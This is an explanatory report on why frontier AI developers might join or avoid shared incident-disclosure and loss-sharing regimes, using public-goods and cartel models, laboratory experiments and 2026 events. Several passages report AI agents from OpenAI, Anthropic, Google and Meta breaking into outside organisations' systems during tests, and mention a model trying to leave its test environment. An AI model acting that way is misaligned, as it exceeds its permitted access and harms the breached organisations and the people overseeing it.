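# Getting Independent AI Developers to Join Shared Incident Disclosure and Loss-Sharing Regimes

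## What are incident disclosure and loss sharing, and who would have to agree to them?

An incident disclosure regime is a set of rules or an agreement under which AI developers report safety incidents to each other, to a government or to the public. Under a loss-sharing regime, several firms pay for harm that one of them caused. Both ideas mainly concern frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models (American state laws identify them by the computing power they use in training). Both also face a free-rider problem, because every developer could gain if all the others disclosed their incidents and helped pay for each other's losses, but each has reasons to leave this to the others.

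Partial disclosure regimes already exist, some voluntary and some written into law. But no group of AI developers is known to have set up a loss-sharing regime by December 2026, so evidence about loss sharing has to come from proposals, economic theory and other industries.

Such incidents have already happened. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* recounts that in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company; Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into outsiders' systems during testing; and Google revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies.

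### What counts as an incident

Definitions of an AI incident vary. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out an influential one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. The harm must have happened. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm, including a near miss, is an "AI hazard" instead.

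The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI harms, defines incidents differently, counting both harm and near harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) classifies an event as near harm if the AI system helped start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something independent of the system stopped it.

One of their examples shows the difference. A cloned voice has fooled someone, who is about to transfer money to the fraudster when a bank employee steps in. For the database this is an incident, provided that documents support the story. For the OECD, which treats financial harm as harm to property, no money moved and the event is only a hazard. (One could argue that the victim's distress was already a harm to health, since the OECD includes psychological harm. The boundary is soft.)

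When a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the database does not usually count the event as near harm, because the robot's built-in safeguard worked. By the same reasoning, the database would probably not count a model's attempt to leave its test environment if a working barrier stopped it, although rival developers would very much want to know about the attempt.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that most policy-oriented ones require harm to have already occurred. The laws that require developers to report use even narrower terms. A regime that adopts the OECD's definition of "incident" but not its definition of "hazard" would therefore miss most of the early warnings.

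### Who hears about it, and who gains

Disclosure among developers prevents repeat incidents more directly than other kinds of disclosure. If one company finds a trick that gets past its safeguards, the same trick may well work on a competitor's model, and a competitor that is told about it can fix the weakness before anyone exploits it. The recipients benefit, but the company that discloses gets something back only if the others also disclose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body with six member companies, describes this kind of exchange as continuous, running in several directions and heavily dependent on trust.

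Disclosure to a government goes one way, from the company to an authority. A specific event triggers the report, which is usually required by law. The authority gains an overview that no single company has, and the public benefits if the authority can act on it. The company gains little directly beyond having complied.

Public disclosure benefits the widest range of people, including customers choosing between models, people who suffered harm and may not know the cause, researchers, investors, and insurers trying to set a price. Competitors also benefit, without giving anything in return. Without public disclosure, outsiders depend on the press. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that draws on more than 150,000 news articles a day and picks out between 10 and 30 incidents and hazards (the OECD gives both figures). Because the system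 relies on news reports, it misses events that only a developer's own staff saw, unless someone tells the press.

Real incident reporting systems differ in more than who sees the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes them along seven dimensions, including who submits the report, whether reporting is mandatory, whether the reporter stays anonymous and what happens after a report is submitted.

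Mandatory reporting can also discourage voluntary sharing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will tell their rivals less about problems if doing so creates a duty to tell the government, and it would prefer to leave near misses to voluntary channels. The warning is partly self-interested, since the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, but the incentive it describes is real.

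### How loss sharing differs from insurance

In ordinary insurance, a company pays a premium to an outside insurer, which pays claims up to a limit. The insurer spreads the risk over many customers and does not compete with them. Under loss sharing, the other developers provide the money for claims.

Suppose a developer causes $50 billion of harm, holds $1 billion of insurance and can raise another $30 billion itself. Its victims would be left uncompensated for the remaining $19 billion. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that the other frontier developers pay that remainder. Friedman models this arrangement, called shared residual liability, on the American state funds that pay claims when an insurance company fails.

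A mutual, which is an insurer owned by the firms it insures, lies between the two. It collects premiums and pays claims like any insurer, but its members share the profits and losses. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that would cover a few major AI developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, which has an interest in the market growing, but expects that governments would have to require the insurance for such a body to form.

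### The parties at the end of 2026

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, graded the safety practices of nine leading developers in July. The table gives those grades and adds Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developer Moonshot, which any agreement would have to consider. It also shows which companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum and which signed the voluntary White House accord on AI safety of September 2026.

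| Developer | Home | Safety grade | Forum member | Accord signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | US | C | yes | yes |
| Google (DeepMind) | US | C | yes | yes |
| Meta | US | D+ | yes | yes |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | US | F | no | yes |
| Microsoft | US | not graded | yes | no |
| Amazon | US | not graded | yes | no |
| Z.ai | China | D- | no | no |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | no | no |
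| DeepSeek | China | F | no | no |
| Moonshot | China | not graded | no | no |
| Mistral | France | F | no | no |

The chip maker Nvidia was the sixth signatory of the accord, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Only four companies are in both groups, and no Chinese or European developer is in either.

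Some of these companies are not entirely independent of each other. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* points out that Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. If Anthropic caused a catastrophe, both would lose money on their Anthropic shares before they had to pay anything under a loss-sharing regime.

The developers differ greatly in size. Anthropic priced its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, and SpaceX went public in June at about $1.77 trillion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI vs SpaceX IPO* (2026). *Anthropic's $1.4 Trillion IPO Is Nov. 19* (Duprey, 2026) puts the American leaders' revenue at ten times that of their Chinese rivals, a rough figure from an investor site. If developers split a large loss equally, a share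 that Google could bear could ruin Mistral. If they split losses in proportion to revenue, the American companies would pay for nearly everything, including accidents abroad.

Developers also differ in how risky they are, though nobody can measure this well. The grades run from C+ to F, and a developer near the top would obviously object to sharing the losses of one at the bottom. But the grades are a poor measure of accident risk, because seven reviewers assigned them by judging policies and published evidence. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, so a careful but secretive company would score badly.

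Nationality also complicates agreement, because a report about a weakness in a model can double as instructions for attacking it, and American and Chinese companies would hesitate to send such reports to each other. In November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, as Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported. LawAI argues that China has no reason to accept a safety deal that fixes it in second place. That argument concerns governments and a slowdown in AI development, but a Chinese developer could make a similar one about rules written by its American competitors.

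Another group, overlapping with the Chinese and European developers, publishes downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model on their own machines. The publisher may never learn of an incident, and cannot withdraw the copies after one. It is also unclear who is responsible for an accident when someone else has modified the model. A regime that left these publishers out would be simpler, but their models trail closed ones by only about four months on average, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI cited by Hürriyet Daily News. At Vercel, a platform that routes requests to many models, open models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April, though Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Measuring members' shares of the industry by revenue would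 therefore give very different results from measuring them by use.

### Some terms from economics and law

A developer that reads its rivals' incident reports but files none of its own is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. A neighbour who drives on a shared lane all winter but never pays towards clearing the snow does the same.

Holding out means refusing to join until the others, who need the holdout's consent or participation, offer better terms. If a builder wants to clear a block, the last homeowner to sell can ask for far more than the first. Unlike a free rider, who is content to stay outside, a holdout intends to join eventually.

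A driver with $2,000 in the bank and no insurance who causes a $100,000 crash is judgment-proof, meaning that he cannot pay the full damages and so is not deterred by the part he cannot pay. Even very rich companies can be judgment-proof if the harm is big enough. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The largest developers could cover the first sum on paper. The second is almost four times the combined value of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX at the prices above, so even a pool of all three would leave most of it unpaid. Valuations also don't measure the cash available to pay damages. Anthropic, for example, has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes regardless of how its business does.

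The standard objection to loss sharing is moral hazard, which means taking less care because others will bear part of the loss, as people do with a rental car when they have bought full cover. Friedman replies that a judgment-proof company, one that can't pay the damages it would owe, already behaves this way because the public bears the loss without having agreed to it. Friedman adds that rivals sharing the loss could at least object.

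Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest parties to join a pool, and the safest to leave it, when everyone pays similar rates. Just as an all-you-can-eat restaurant attracts hungry customers, a loss-sharing regime with one flat rate would attract careless developers and lose careful ones.

### Why each regime affects the other

Trout lists several ways insurers keep their customers careful, including premiums that follow each customer's risk, monitoring, conditions on coverage and refusing claims when a customer has broken the terms. All of these depend on knowing what happens inside the customer's business. Developers who shared losses would in effect be insuring their competitors. They would want to know about near misses as well as accidents, since a near miss may be the only warning before a loss they have to help pay for. Friedman considers it a merit of the scheme that companies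 with money at stake would watch each other. That is plausible, but no AI developer has yet had to do it.

Reporting an incident can expose a company to legal claims. A victim's lawyer could later use a memo showing that the developer already knew how its model could slip past a safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum says that information sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear legal liability, penalties or a competitive disadvantage. Loss sharing could add to that fear, because rivals reading the report would have a financial reason to argue that the company was careless. If members' shares of losses depended on their incident records, each honest report could increase the reporting company's payments, but if shares were set without regard to those records, careful members would pay at the same rate as careless ones.

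Friedman's scheme also depends on disclosure. It applies only after a court, or some equivalent, has found a developer liable, and Friedman concedes that it loses its force if such findings are rare. Findings of liability require evidence, and much of that evidence would be in incident records that developers have reason not to write.

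## Why would a developer stay out of an arrangement that benefits all of them?

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic answer in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If everyone in a group enjoys a benefit whether or not they contribute to it, each member does better by letting the others contribute, and the group ends up with too little of something they all want. Economists call such a benefit a public good. Olson expected small groups to manage better than large ones, because in a small group one member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify providing it alone. With about a dozen frontier developers, the industry is a small group by most standards.

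Fewer AI accidents would be a public good for developers, because a disaster at one company would probably drive away customers and bring hasty laws for all of them. Each developer therefore gains when its rivals learn from incidents, even if it never reports its own.

### An example with eight developers

Suppose eight identical developers could join an incident disclosure regime. Joining costs each member 2.5 in staff time, legal exposure and embarrassment (the units could be tens of millions of dollars). Each member's reports are worth 1 to every developer, including itself. A developer that joined alone would lose 1.5 on balance, so nobody does. With *s* members, each member nets *s* − 2.5 and each outsider gets *s*. The regime goes ahead only if at least three developers join, because with fewer, the members would be better off without it.

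| Members | Net gain of each member | Gain of each outsider | Total for all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 (no regime) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 22 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 27.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 33 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 7 | 38.5 |
| 8 | 5.5 | – | 44 |

A coalition of three is stable. Each member nets 0.5, and if one left, the other two would lose money by continuing, so they would stop and the leaver would get nothing. No outsider wants to join, because outsiders already get 3 for free and would net only 1.5 as a fourth member. Larger coalitions shrink. For example, if one of four members leaves, the other three continue, and the leaver's net payoff rises from 1.5 to 3.

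The three members produce a total gain of 16.5, compared with 44 if all eight developers joined. Every developer is better off than with no regime, but each would rather be one of the five outside it.

McEvoy, in *Not It*, uses the same model, in which the smallest coalition worth having is the cost of joining divided by the benefit, rounded up. This has an odd consequence for anyone hoping to make disclosure cheaper. If a legal protection cut the cost from 2.5 to 1.5, two members would be enough to make the regime worthwhile, so the stable coalition would shrink to two and the total gain would fall to 13. Only when the cost drops below 1, which is what a developer gains from its own reports, does everyone join, and at that point they need no agreement. (People in experiments don't follow the formula this closely.)

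### Cartels and treaties

This test of stability comes from research on cartels. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d’Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) studied an industry in which some firms jointly restrict output to raise the price, while the rest sell as much as they like at that price. They called a cartel internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. Both comparisons include the change in price that the firm's move would cause.

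When firms are identical, those outside a cartel always earn more than its members. D'Aspremont and colleagues quote the economist George Stigler, who observed that the promoter of a merger gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". They still proved that some stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite, because a firm's departure can lower the price enough to hurt that firm. The stable cartel may be very small, and in one of their examples it has only three members whether the industry has four firms or four hundred.

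Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that treaties no outside body can enforce achieve little when many countries share the resource. The UN's food agency, FAO, published a worked example of Barrett's model in which ten identical countries decide how much pollution to cut. A stable treaty includes three of the ten countries and raises total net benefits from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise them to 200,000.

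The members of Barrett's treaty cut more pollution when another country joins and less when one leaves. This rewards joining and punishes leaving, but in a large group one departure affects the others so little that their response is too weak to deter anyone. There are few enough frontier developers for a single departure to matter, which favours cooperation among them.

### Requiring everyone to join

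Under a minimum participation rule, an agreement binds nobody until a stated number or share of parties has joined. Such rules are common in treaties. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 parties that together accounted for 55 percent of 1990 emissions, and a convention on the north-east Atlantic needed all 13 of its parties, according to *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011).

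Suppose the eight developers agree that the arrangement binds no one until all eight have joined. A single refusal then leaves everyone with 0, so a developer can no longer get 3 or 7 by staying out. Each now chooses between 5.5 if everyone joins and 0 otherwise, so all of them join.

Companies tempted to free ride may still accept such a rule. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) showed that parties can end up with a binding minimum even when they choose it themselves. McEvoy and colleagues give a simple reason, which the example can illustrate. Before a developer knows whether it will be inside or outside a coalition of three, it has three chances in eight of getting 0.5 and five in eight of getting 3, or about 2.06 on average. The all-eight rule offers 5.5. This reasoning fails for a developer already confident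 of being outside, since it would give up a certain 3 for a deal that might collapse.

The rule also gives every developer a veto. The last one to sign can demand a payment, because the other seven get nothing without its signature. In principle, they would pay up to 38.5 in total, which is everything they stand to gain. If several developers try this at once, their demands may add up to more than the deal is worth.

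There is a further weakness. If one developer refuses, the other seven can still gain 4.5 each by dropping the rule and going ahead without it. Keeping to the rule would cost them 31.5 in total, for the sake of having meant what they said. A developer that expects them to give in will refuse and look forward to 7 instead of 5.5. And if one can reason this way, so can the next, until only three members remain. (The holdout's bargaining power falls too. Once the seven are willing to go ahead alone, the eighth signature is worth only 1 to each of them, so they would pay at most 7 for it.)

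Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, questioned the theorem's claim that people who can bargain and enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. They argued that if bargaining is truly voluntary, each party first decides whether to take part, and only those who do can strike a deal. In their model, the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient result. Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, tested the idea in an experiment, and their subjects also fell short of full efficiency.

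The example suggests why small costs matter. Under the all-eight rule, a developer that expects another to refuse loses nothing by signing, because it won't be bound. But if signing costs even a few weeks of lawyers' time, the developer would spend that money for nothing, so it waits to see what the others do. If they all wait, the deal fails even though all of them wanted it.

### What people do in the laboratory

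Whether an all-or-nothing rule works depends largely on whether people will reject a profitable deal because someone else is free riding, and quite often they will. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009), 88 people in Amsterdam played in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds. Each player started each round with 20 points and could put any number of them into a common fund. For every point put in, the fund paid each player in the group 0.4 points, or 0.65 in a second version.

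Before contributing, players said whether they would join an organisation whose members had to contribute all 20 points. Those who were willing then learned how many others were, and the organisation formed only if all of them confirmed. In purely monetary terms, the organisation was worthwhile with at least three members in the first version and at least two in the second.

When all four players were willing, they formed an organisation 69 percent of the time in the first version and 91 percent in the second. When only three were willing, they formed one 23 and 37 percent of the time, even though each of the three would have earned more by doing so. Most of the organisations that formed therefore included all four players (83 percent in the first version and 68 percent in the second). Having the option to form an organisation raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points in the first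 version. In the second, they rose from 12.4 to 14.1, an increase that could be due to chance.

This makes an all-or-nothing threat more believable than the arithmetic alone suggests, but the result may not carry over from four students to eight companies. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of falling behind others. Their formula takes a player's earnings and subtracts the average amount by which the others are ahead, multiplied by a weight for how much this bothers the player. In the first version of the game, a weight just above 0.48 was enough for a player to turn down an organisation of three. For seven developers facing one refuser, the required weight is 12.6, because they would give up far more by refusing and have only one free rider to resent. Fairness alone is unlikely to move a board that much, but competition might, since a rival that saves the cost of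 disclosure can spend the money on winning customers.

Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, found no sign that requiring fewer members to join helped. They put 196 people, mostly students in Hamburg, into groups of four for ten rounds of a similar game and assigned each group one of three rules. When the rule required all four to join, groups formed an institution in 57 percent of rounds and contributed an average of 13.6 points out of 20. When it required only three, they formed one in 44 percent of rounds and contributed 9.3. Only the difference in contributions was statistically significant.

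Their third rule first required all four players to join and, if that failed, let the group try again with three. This rule is relevant to a developer that expects the others to go ahead without it. Players who knew about the second chance were less likely to sign up at the first attempt. Groups got all four members in 35 percent of rounds, down from 57 percent under the strict rule. Average contributions, at 12.4 points, were not significantly lower, so the fallback did limited harm. But a drafter who adds a fallback should expect some parties to wait for it.

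Letting participants choose the membership rule gives better results, at least when everyone's contribution is useful. In the experiment by McEvoy and colleagues, 72 subjects in groups of six voted on a minimum membership and then decided whether to join. When every contribution added to the benefit, groups chose a minimum of six in 86 of 120 rounds, and the coalition formed in 95 percent of those rounds. In other sessions, contributions beyond the third added nothing, so the efficient solution was for three members to contribute and three to free ride. Groups chose a minimum of three in 59 of 120 rounds but formed the coalition in only 28 of them. In 18 of the 31 failures, the person who blocked the coalition had voted for the three-member minimum.

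A few rich developers might supply nearly all the money in a loss-sharing pool. A rule that counted only those companies would be efficient in theory, but they could well refuse to pay while the others paid nothing.

The timing of decisions also affects who joins. In *Not It*, McEvoy let groups of ten watch each other's decisions in real time. In theory the best move is to refuse early and publicly, so that those still undecided have to join. When three members were enough, most of the first four to decide joined anyway, and later players held back, hoping others would fill the places. Coalitions formed in 96 percent of trials and had 4.3 members on average, more than the theory predicts. When joining cost more and the coalition needed six members, at least half the players in each of the first four positions refused, and coalitions formed in only 62 percent of trials. McEvoy could not tell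 whether the other coalitions failed because six people are harder to coordinate or because some players wanted to punish free riders.

In all these main experiments, members had to contribute once a coalition had formed, so the results are only about joining. A developer that joins a disclosure regime can still leave its worst incident out of its reports. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. Penalties or members-only benefits would change the payoffs above.

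### How a loss pool can empty

A loss-sharing regime also faces adverse selection, which can drive out its members step by step. Suppose the eight developers now have expected losses of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80 a year. A pool that covers all eight at a flat rate has to charge each of them 45. Each developer is willing to pay up to 8 more than its own expected loss to be covered.

The three safest developers would pay at most 18, 28 and 38, so they leave. The remaining five have an average expected loss of 60, so the pool raises its rate to 60. The developers with expected losses of 40 and 50 then leave, because they would pay no more than 48 and 58. The rate rises to 70, and the developer with an expected loss of 60 leaves. The two most dangerous developers stay and pay 75 each, since even the safer of them would pay 78, but the pool has lost the six others, whose money would have made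 it useful.

A minimum participation rule does not solve this. The safest developer values cover at 18 and would have to pay 45 for it, so it would rather have no pool at all than a complete one. It isn't free riding, and making its refusal decisive only allows it to stop the pool for everyone. What would work in the example is to charge each developer its own expected loss plus, say, 4, which all eight would accept. But that requires a measure of each company's risk that the others trust, and the available safety grades are a long way from that. (Pools can also turn away applicants that don't meet their standards, as some industry funds do.)

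How fast a pool empties depends on how much its members value being covered. If each developer would pay 35 above its expected loss instead of 8, all of them would stay at the flat rate. A company worried about a large but survivable loss might pay that much. It would have less reason to do so for the losses that shared residual liability is meant to cover, because Friedman's scheme begins to pay only when the responsible developer has run out of money. By then its shareholders have probably lost nearly everything, and the payment goes to the victims. A developer would therefore gain little from the cover while taking on part of everyone else's losses. Both safe and risky developers would have reason to stay out. As in the disclosure example, the benefit (perhaps public trust or milder regulation) would be shared, but each developer would bear its own cost of joining.

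The example also assumes that developers know their own risk. Nobody has good figures for the chance of an AI catastrophe, and if developers know as little about their own risk as the pool does, the safer ones have less reason to leave. But overconfidence could keep developers out. If all eight had the same true expected loss of 45 but each thought its own was 30, none would pay more than 38, and the pool would never start.

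### Repeated dealings, unequal size and side payments

Developers deal with each other year after year, so they have more ways to respond to a free rider. Suppose all eight have joined and each threatens to quit for good if anyone leaves. A leaver would get 7 once and then nothing, while staying brings 5.5 every year. Any developer that values a dollar next year at more than about 21 cents today does better by staying.

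The threat has the same weakness as the all-eight rule. Carrying it out would cost each of the other seven 4.5 a year, and they could easily talk each other out of it. Barrett examined an endlessly repeated game in which countries can renegotiate in this way, and again found little improvement when many countries are involved. Repetition also gives a company less reason to cooperate if it expects to be far ahead of its rivals, or out of business, within a couple of years, as some AI developers plausibly do.

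Differences in size can make an arrangement easier to start. If one of the eight were so large that every member's reports were worth 3 to it instead of 1, it would disclose even if nobody else did, and the other seven would each get 1 without disclosing anything. Olson described this as a tendency for the small to exploit the great. The FAO text notes that an agreement among unequal countries is easier to imagine because those with the most to gain are the obvious ones to go first, although several outcomes may then be stable. McEvoy and colleagues tested groups in which three players earned 5 from each contribution and the other three earned 4. Where full membership was efficient, coalitions formed in 82 percent of rounds, compared with 88 percent in groups of equal players, a difference that could be chance. But Google and Mistral are far more unequal than those players were.

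When parties are this unequal, a minimum number of members is a poor condition for an agreement to take effect. Kyoto's rule was meant to address this by requiring members to account for a minimum share of emissions, but the protocol still took effect without the United States. A rule for AI developers would also need to require a minimum share of some measure of size, such as revenue or use.

The cartel model of d'Aspremont and colleagues rules out payments between firms. Allowing payments could bring in all eight developers in the example. Suppose that three have firmly committed to joining. They could offer each of the other five 1.5 to join, which would bring each one's gain to 7, as much as it could get by being the only outsider. Each of the three would pay 2.5 and keep 3, instead of the 0.5 it would gain in a coalition of three. None of the eight would be worse off than in that smaller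 coalition. But the five who held back would gain more than twice as much as the three who committed, so every developer would prefer to let others commit first.

### Where AI developers differ from the model

Some of the differences make cooperation easier. Reports that circulate only among members are not a public good, because outsiders can be excluded. If outsiders got nothing, a fourth developer would compare 1.5 with 0 and join, and so would the rest. The free-rider problem is most serious for benefits that no one can keep from outsiders, such as public reports and the industry's reputation. Ownership also helps a little. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, so they have some reason to want it to learn from their accidents.

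Agreement would be harder in practice for other reasons too. The model has a fixed list of eight developers, but a real list would change as new companies catch up, and each newcomer would raise the question of who has to join again. An all-in rule that includes the Chinese developers gives a veto to companies whose governments may not want an agreement. Leaving them out means accepting free riders from the start, which people in the experiments often refused to do.

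Developers may also disagree about what joining is worth. In the example, every developer knows that joining costs 2.5 and that each member's reports are worth 1. Real companies would have to guess how much a rival's report helps them and how much one of their own might hurt them in court. A company that puts the cost at 10 instead of 2.5 would turn down the all-eight agreement even if every other developer had signed, because it would expect to lose 2 while each of the others expected to gain 5.5.

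## What does a developer risk by disclosing an incident, and what has been disclosed?

Until recently, developers had little evidence of how disclosing an incident would harm them. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each reported that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The reactions to those reports are the best evidence so far of how disclosure harms and benefits a developer.

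### What disclosure costs

OpenAI soon faced the legal risk of reporting an incident. On August 3, thirteen days after OpenAI's first report, the attorneys general of 15 US states told the company that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the other signatories listed 11 categories of documents for OpenAI to preserve, and defined three of them partly in words from OpenAI's own posts. They warned that courts could penalise the company if it failed to keep the documents, and asked it to stop such tests until it could show that it ran them safely. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) opened an investigation and issued a subpoena. It is unclear how much of this OpenAI could have avoided by publishing less, because the attorneys general also relied on news reports and on Hugging Face's account.

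Disclosure also draws legislators' attention. Two days after Meta released a statement of a few sentences about its incident, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) sent the company several pages of questions. She asked for complete transcripts, a time-stamped timeline and an explanation of any earlier incidents it had not disclosed. In the House, two representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example. OpenAI's report gave them a better argument for a bill they already wanted. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, dates the draft to July 13, before anyone had disclosed the breach.

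The effect on customers and investors is harder to see. OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing when it made its disclosure, so it had more reason than usual to worry about its reputation. Anthropic received a high valuation in November, less than four months after it reported its incidents. Investors clearly did not abandon the company, though they might have paid more if there had been nothing to report.

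A developer deciding whether to disclose an incident should count only the losses it could avoid by staying silent. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run after the breach, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes significant costs and delays to the company's research. Most of these came from fixing the problem, which a responsible company would have had to do even if it had kept the incident private.

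Competitors, meanwhile, get useful information for free. Anthropic used the details OpenAI published about the breach to build simulated tests for its own models, and thanked OpenAI in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) for publishing them. This is an example of the public good described in the previous section. A rival can also use a report to make itself look better. When Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, it listed several ways they differed from OpenAI's, nearly all flattering to Anthropic.

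### What a developer gets in return

A company that discloses first can choose how to present the incident, but perhaps only briefly. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on July 21 in a post that described OpenAI and Hugging Face as partners in dealing with the incident and included a grateful quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue. Three days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had taken about a week to notice what its models were doing. The Straits Times carried the story as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which adds that OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them when asked.

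Delangue praised OpenAI's cooperation and Anthropic commended the company for publishing, but the Iowa Attorney General accused it of playing down the breach and being vague about it. After Meta became the third company to report an incident, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) quoted two security specialists. One thought the timing meant either a stunt or inattention, and the other suspected the companies of competing over whose model was the most powerful.

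As that second suspicion implies, a developer that admits its model broke into a well-defended company is also advertising the model. OpenAI's first post referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and some customers will have taken that as good news. A leak of private conversations would have no such benefit, so developers may be more willing to disclose failures that show what their models can do than failures that only embarrass them.

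The most concrete gain from disclosure was help from others. OpenAI established what its models had done by comparing its findings with Hugging Face's. It then brought in the security company CrowdStrike, along with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study how AI models behave. It also told the maker of the software its models had exploited, which could then fix it. But a developer can get most of this help without telling the public. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20, a day before its public disclosure.

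### Why silence should give bad news away

According to a well-known economic theory, companies with bad news can't gain by hiding it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a version in 1981. Suppose five developers had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious incidents last year. Investors know these numbers but not which developer had which number, and they lower a company's valuation by 1 unit for each incident they think it had.

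Suppose five developers have had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 incidents, and investors know these figures but not which developer each belongs to. If nobody reports, investors assume an average of 2 incidents each, so the developers with 0 and 1 do better by publishing their records. The three still silent have an average of 3, so the developer with 2 publishes as well. The remaining two have an average of 3.5, so the developer with 3 also publishes. The last developer can stay silent, but investors can now infer that it had 4.

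The argument holds only if companies cannot lie in their reports, reporting costs nothing, and outsiders know that every company has a record to report.

Suppose instead that publishing costs 1.2 in audits and legal exposure. The developers with 0 and 1 still publish, for total losses of 1.2 and 2.2. The developer with 2 would lose 3.2 by publishing but only 3 by staying silent along with the two worst, so it doesn't publish. Robert Verrecchia analysed this case in 1983. If anything, the example understates the problem for AI, because legal exposure grows with the harm done, which makes the incidents that rivals and the public most need to hear about the most expensive to report.

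Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies may stay silent even when reporting is free, if outsiders cannot tell whether a company has anything to report. In a group of ten developers, for example, five might have searched their records and found 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 incidents. The other five have not searched, so they have nothing to publish, but they also had an average of two incidents each. The developers that found 0, 1 and 2 publish. The seven silent developers have an average of about 2.4, so those that found 3 and 4 are better off staying silent and being grouped with those that never searched.

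Dye's condition fits AI developers well. The earliest incident Anthropic reported happened in April, but the company didn't discover the incidents until late July. For those three months, Anthropic said nothing because it didn't know about them, and nobody outside the company could have distinguished this from concealment.

In the example, a developer does better by searching its logs, because it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. It would expect a markdown of about 1.6 if it searched, compared with 2.4 if it didn't. This changes if officials can demand whatever the search finds. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve everything about any earlier case in which its models had entered other people's systems. A developer that expects such a request has a reason not to search its logs.

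### July and August 2026

Hugging Face made the first disclosure on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself and had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to notice odd activity on its own network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face again on July 20 and learned that Hugging Face's investigation had already found the address of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21, within about a day of recognising it and ten days after the break-in began.

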